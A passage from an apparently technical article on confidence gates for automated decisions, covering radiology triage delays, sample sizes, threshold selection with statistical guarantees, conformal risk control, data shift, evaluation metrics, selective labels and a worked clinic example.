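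| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked artery | 120 minutes | 18 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Subdural bleeding | 120 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Subarachnoid bleeding | 120 minutes | 144 minutes | 144 minutes |

A patient with subarachnoid bleeding waits as long as a healthy patient who had the same type of scan, because the tool for subdural bleeding can't tell the two apart. The delay grows as a hospital adds tools. These patients wait 127 minutes with only the artery tool, and the second tool adds 17 minutes. A study of either tool would find a large benefit if it looked only at patients with the condition that tool detects.

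Patients the tool misses wait even longer, 154 minutes on average. Ranking the conditions by urgency has little effect on their wait, since it only changes the order of the marked scans.

A less accurate tool can shorten the wait for patients whose condition no tool covers. When Mastrianni and colleagues made the subdural tool mark more scans, it also marked more subarachnoid cases by mistake. Past a certain point, the subarachnoid patients waited less than they would have without any tools, while the time saved for patients with subdural bleeding shrank.

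The differences are about a fifth smaller if the radiologist finishes the current scan before turning to a marked one. The model also assumes that a patient has at most one condition per type of scan and that the tools make their errors independently. Earlier work checked the single-tool version against clinical data. Mastrianni and colleagues haven't been able to check the multi-tool version because they would need the diagnosis and waiting time of every patient on a radiologist's list, including those with conditions that no tool covers.

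## How to test a confidence gate

Before a gate goes live, a team can test it on held-out data, which are past cases with known right answers that nobody used to build the system or choose its threshold. There need to be enough of these cases, and they need to resemble the ones the gate will handle.

### How many labelled cases

Suppose the clinic's software is right on 90% of the files in one confidence band and 86% of the files above it. This may be an inversion zone, or it may be chance. The number of labelled files needed on each side to tell is:

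n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. n is about 1,030 for accuracies of 90% and 86%, and about 3,840 for 90% and 88%.

Testing a strict gate takes many labelled cases because few of them pass it. Doku's software acted on 3% of hospital stays at a threshold of 0.8, so getting 1,030 stays above that threshold would take about 34,000 labelled ones. Its strictest threshold left about 90 stays. If one of 90 decisions is wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from one in several thousand to roughly one in 17.

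Large differences can be detected in much smaller bands. The top two bands in Doku's hospital data held only 424 and 233 stays, but their accuracies differed by more than three standard errors.

Small steps in a curve of selective accuracy are often sampling noise. Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled files, and a higher threshold cuts the number of accepted files from 200 to 100. Even if the software's true accuracy is 90% at both thresholds, measured selective accuracy will rise or fall by more than two percentage points in about a third of samples.

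Testing every possible zone for inversions also produces false alarms. With ten bands there are 45 possible zones, since a zone can be any run of consecutive bands below the top one. If all ten bands are equally accurate and each comparison has a 5% false-alarm rate, about two zones will look like inversions on average. It is better to choose a few bands before seeing the labels and to check any suspected inversion on new cases.

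### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Choosing the lowest threshold whose held-out error rate is within the target can miss that target on new cases. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) simulated this method with 200 labelled cases and a 5% target. The chosen threshold missed the target in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. The method compares up to 200 thresholds and takes the lowest one that passes, so it favours thresholds whose held-out error rate is low by chance.

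Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the observed error rate with an upper bound. Their algorithm allows a total probability δ that the guarantee fails:

1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence.
2. Try the threshold at the middle of the list, and count the m cases it accepts and the k errors among them.
3. Find the error rate b at which k or fewer errors in m cases would have a probability of only δ′. This is the solution of Σ C(m, j) b^j (1 − b)^(m−j) = δ′, summed over j from 0 to k.
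4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold next. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. Keep halving the range, and return the last threshold with its bound.

Each step gets δ′, which is δ divided by the number of steps. The last step may have missed the target, so the operator has to check the returned bound.

On the CIFAR-10 photographs, with about 5,000 labelled images, a 1% error target and δ = 0.001, the algorithm returned an error bound of 0.99%. On new images, the gate accepted 78.6%, and the classifier got 0.92% of those wrong. Without a gate, the classifier got about 6.5% wrong.

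An inversion zone can send the search the wrong way, so that it misses a lower threshold that would have passed, but it doesn't by itself invalidate the bound. The proof also has a gap. It divides δ among the 13 thresholds the search visits, but which thresholds those are depends on the labels seen at earlier steps. Zhou and Wang divide δ by the total number of candidate thresholds, which is safer. With 200 candidates and δ = 0.1, their version needs at least 73 accepted cases with no errors to certify a 10% target, and 149 for a 5% target.

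Correcting for multiple candidate gates loosens the bound on the error rate, as Gogulapati's image classifier shows. At one threshold, it accepted 846 of 1,000 labelled images and got 15 of them wrong, or 1.8%. An upper bound on the error rate for that threshold alone would be about 2.7%. Gogulapati corrected for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, which raised the bound to 4.0%, still within the 5% target. On new images, the gate accepted 84.8%, with an error rate of 2.05%. With only 250 labelled images, the best certified gate accepted about 71%.

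*Learn then Test* turns the choice of threshold into a series of statistical tests, as Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe:

1. List the candidate thresholds. For each, start from the assumption that its error rate is above the target.
2. Calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing so few errors if that assumption were true.
3. Keep the thresholds whose p-values are low enough after a correction for testing several at once.

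The simplest correction for testing several thresholds is to divide δ by their number. Alternatively, one can fix an order in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, test each threshold at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. This needs no correction because an error requires the first bad threshold tested to pass, which happens with probability at most δ.

Neither version requires accuracy to rise with the threshold, but the ordered version can lose a lot of coverage when accuracy doesn't rise. For example, the top band of the earlier four-band system with an inversion zone is exactly 70% accurate. If the target is also 70%, the first test will usually fail and the system will then never act, even though a threshold that keeps the top three bands meets the target. Testing all four thresholds separately would find that threshold, given enough data.

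### Why conformal risk control needs a loss that moves one way

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) offers a weaker guarantee than the methods above. It keeps the average loss within a target α over all the labelled samples a team might have drawn, whereas the other methods' guarantees hold for nearly every sample. A clinic sets its threshold from one sample, so I think the stronger guarantee is closer to what it needs.

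The method gives every case a loss between 0 and 1. At each threshold, it adds up the losses on the n labelled cases, adds 1 to allow for the worst possible loss on the next case, and divides by n + 1. It picks the lowest threshold at which the result is at most α. The proof requires that raising the threshold never increases the loss on any case.

A loss of 1 when the system acts and is wrong, and 0 otherwise, meets this condition. But its average is the share of all cases that the system decides wrongly, and a clinic usually wants to limit the error rate among the cases the system decides. That requires a different loss:

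loss = 1 if the system acts and is wrong, 0 if it acts and is right, α if it withholds

The average of this loss is at most α exactly when the error rate among automatic decisions is at most α. With α = 0.1, withholding a wrong decision lowers the loss from 1 to 0.1, but withholding a right one raises it from 0 to 0.1, so the condition fails for every case the system gets right.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) analyses a counterexample in which every threshold but the last misses the target and the errors in their measured losses are independent. Suppose there are 100 bad thresholds with a true average loss of 15%, the target is 10%, and the team has 100 labelled cases. Each bad threshold has about a 5% chance of appearing to meet the target, so the method almost always finds one that does, and the average loss is about 15%. A real gate is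 less vulnerable to this because neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same cases, so their errors are correlated.

Aldirawi and colleagues prove that the excess over the target shrinks as the sample grows, even for losses that can rise or fall as the threshold increases. With 100 candidate thresholds, the excess is at most 0.056 for 1,000 labelled cases and 0.018 for 10,000. Doubling the number of thresholds raises these limits only slightly.

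Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, instead asks how much the result changes when one labelled case is removed. If the chosen threshold barely moves, the excess over the target error rate is small, and the team can lower the target by that amount. A score that ranks cases well gives a stable threshold because the error rate crosses the target only once as the threshold changes. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 labelled images and a 90% accuracy target, the estimated excess was 0.006. Accuracy was just under 90% without the correction, just over 90% with it, and well over 90% with *Learn then Test*, which accepted fewer images. The estimate comes from resampling the labelled images, and Angelopoulos does not prove that it is reliable.

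The excess error rate among automatic decisions is the excess average loss divided by coverage. Angelopoulos's formula for selective accuracy omits this division. An excess loss of 0.006 becomes an excess error rate of 0.75 percentage points at 80% coverage and 6 points at 10% coverage.

Other recent methods start from a similar loss. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) forces the average loss curve to be monotonic, and its guarantee holds only as the sample becomes large. *LEC* (2025) applies the constraint to pairs of models as well as to single models, so a question that one model declines to answer can go to the other. This suits a gate with an automatic fallback, because the error limit covers both models' answers.

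### When held-out data and live data differ

All these guarantees assume that the labelled cases and the later ones are interchangeable, as if they had been shuffled together and then split. Zhou and Wang deliberately broke this assumption when testing a detector of AI-generated images. They set a threshold using fakes from four image generators and tested it on fakes from three others, with an error target of 20%. The binomial rule always met the target when the test set included at most one of the three hardest generators. It missed the target in 21% of runs with two of them and in every run with all three.

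Applying the strictest threshold required by any known group restored the target in most runs. But in a simulation with a 10% target, this cut coverage from 62% to 2%, and the method gives no guarantee for unseen groups.

A team should therefore split its held-out data twice, once at random and once by hospital, month or whatever else is likely to change. If the gate passes on the random split but fails on the second, the change in the data is probably the cause. A new threshold may not help, since Doku's updated thresholds could not fix a score that ranked later cases badly.

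### One number for the whole curve

Researchers who compare confidence scores usually report the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted cases averaged over all levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better, and for the ten patient files it is 0.22.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this average gives far too much weight to a few confident errors. Among 1,000 cases, an error on the most confident case counts 3.2 times as much as an error on the hundredth most confident. On CIFAR-10, AURC ranked one method above another that had higher accuracy and better sorting, largely because the second method had made a few very confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled images.

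Their replacement, AUGRC, averages the share of all cases that the system decides wrongly:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

For the ten files, this is 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13. An error on the most confident of 1,000 cases now counts only 1.1 times as much as one on the hundredth. Switching to AUGRC changed the three best of 13 methods on five of six datasets. The change seems right for comparing methods in general, but a clinic that will run a strict gate has good reason to care about confident errors.

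Neither number shows where on the curve the errors are. The table compares the four-band system with one that has no inversion zone.

| Accuracy by band, lowest confidence first | All four bands | Top three | Top two | Top band only | AURC | AUGRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50, 0.90, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.675 | 0.733 | 0.650 | 0.700 | 0.308 | 0.153 |
| 0.65, 0.67, 0.68, 0.70 | 0.675 | 0.683 | 0.690 | 0.700 | 0.310 | 0.158 |

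The system with the inversion zone looks better on both measures, but a clinic using it to decide half its files automatically would be right on 65% of them, compared with 69% with the other system. A team should look at the curve itself, at least near the thresholds it might use.

### Outcomes nobody observes

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan (*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, 2020). A court learns whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only if the judge releases them. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. Because of them, a gate's own records are a poor guide to how any other threshold would perform.

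Suppose a lender's software approves loans at scores of 0.7 and above, and loan officers interview everyone else. The officers approve a fifth of the applicants scoring 0.6 to 0.7, and 92% of those approved repay. If 80% of the applicants they refused would have repaid, the rate for the whole band is 82%, so the lender would overestimate repayment if it relied on the 92% to lower the threshold to 0.6. The lender could correct for this bias if it had recorded what the officers learned in the interviews. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that the bias remains without such records.

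De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when nothing relevant is missing from the records. One reason is that a correction needs some observed outcomes for every kind of case, and a fixed rule can leave some kinds with none. Retraining on accepted cases makes the problem worse, because each model's decisions then determine the next model's training data.

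The remedy depends on whether the decision changes the outcome. The right care pathway for a patient file is the same whoever chooses it, so the clinic can let the software record a choice for every file, including those where it withholds a decision, and ask a panel to decide a random sample of accepted and withheld files without seeing anyone else's answer. Where even a panel cannot know the truth, its judgement may be the best available. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses expert guesses in this way for neurological patients whose treatment left their chance of recovery unobserved.

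Loans, advertisements and film rankings do change the outcome, so the operator has to reverse the gate's decision at random for a small share of cases and log the probability of each decision. It can then estimate how another gate would have done:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ outcome / (probability of the decision taken)

The sum covers only the cases where the logged decision matches the one the other gate would have made. Suppose a film service has 1,000 users with low confidence scores. It keeps the popularity ranking for 950 of them and shows a random 50 the personalised one. If 20 of the 50 watch something, each counts 20 times, so the estimate for personalising everyone is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. If 285 of the other 950 watch something, the rate for the popularity ranking is 30%. With only 50 users in the random group, this ten-point gap could still be chance. A random group of about 200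 would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

Logged clicks need another correction, because people rarely look far down a list. Suppose 80% of users look at rank 1 and 20% look at rank 5. A film at rank 1 that gets 40 clicks per 1,000 users gets 50 per 1,000 people who look at it, while a film at rank 5 that gets 12 clicks per 1,000 users gets 60. The second film is probably the better choice. The service can estimate how often people look at each rank by swapping neighbouring films for a few randomly chosen users. Reweighting clicks can't help evaluate a film that the service never showed.

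### A worked checklist

Suppose a clinic receives 100 files a day, and its software currently decides all of them. The clinic plans to send every file scoring below 0.8 to clinicians, who work around the clock and can review 42 files a day. It sets its requirements before seeing any labels. It must be 95% confident that at most 10% of automatic decisions are wrong. No group's observed error rate may exceed 10%, clinicians must do better than the software on the files they receive, and the average wait must be under four hours.

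A panel then finds the right pathway for 3,000 recent files chosen at random. The software and a clinician decide each file separately. Some patients have short medical records because they moved to the area recently.

| Files | Number | Software right | Clinicians right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long record, score 0.8 or more | 1,620 | 95% | 93% |
| Short record, score 0.8 or more | 180 | 85% | 95% |
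| Long record, score 0.7 to 0.8 | 330 | 80% | 78% |
| Long record, score below 0.7 | 600 | 55% | 75% |
| Short record, score below 0.8 | 270 | 50% | 80% |

1. **Accuracy.** The software would decide 1,800 of these files and get 108 wrong, or 6%. The binomial bound is about 7%, so the gate passes. In three equal bands above the threshold, accuracy is 92%, 94% and 96%, with no sign of an inversion.
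2. **Groups.** The error rate is 5% for long records and 15% for short ones, so the gate fails. If the true rate for short records were 10%, a result this bad on 180 files would have a probability of about 2%. Coverage is also lower for short records, at 40% compared with 64%.
3. **Fallback.** On the 1,200 withheld files, clinicians are right 77% of the time and the software 61%, so the gate passes on average. But clinicians are no better than the software on long records scoring 0.7 to 0.8, so those reviews gain nothing.
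4. **Delay.** The gate would defer 40 files a day. By the simple queue formula, the average wait is 1/(42 − 40) of a day, or 12 hours, and the gate fails.

The clinic can fix both failures by sending every short record to clinicians and letting the software decide long records when its confidence is at least 0.7. This defers 35 files a day and cuts their average wait to 3.4 hours. Patients with short records now always wait, but their average wait falls from 7.2 hours to 3.4, because 60% of them would have waited 12 hours under the original gate. Across all files, 80.7% of decisions are right with no gate, 87.2% with the original gate and 88.0% with the revised one.

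The software's error rate under the revised gate is 7.5%, with an upper bound of 8.6%. But the clinic designed this gate after looking at the labels, so the bound is no longer guaranteed to hold. The clinic needs to test the gate on new files. If the error rate stays the same, 1,000 files would be just enough, because they would give about 650 automatic decisions with 49 errors, and an upper bound of about 9.5%.

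After launch, the panel should keep checking three random automatic decisions a day. Clinicians who are already reviewing files should not do these checks, because three more files a day would raise the average wait to six hours. In a quarter the panel would check about 270 decisions, enough to notice if the error rate doubled, but probably not if it rose by two percentage points.
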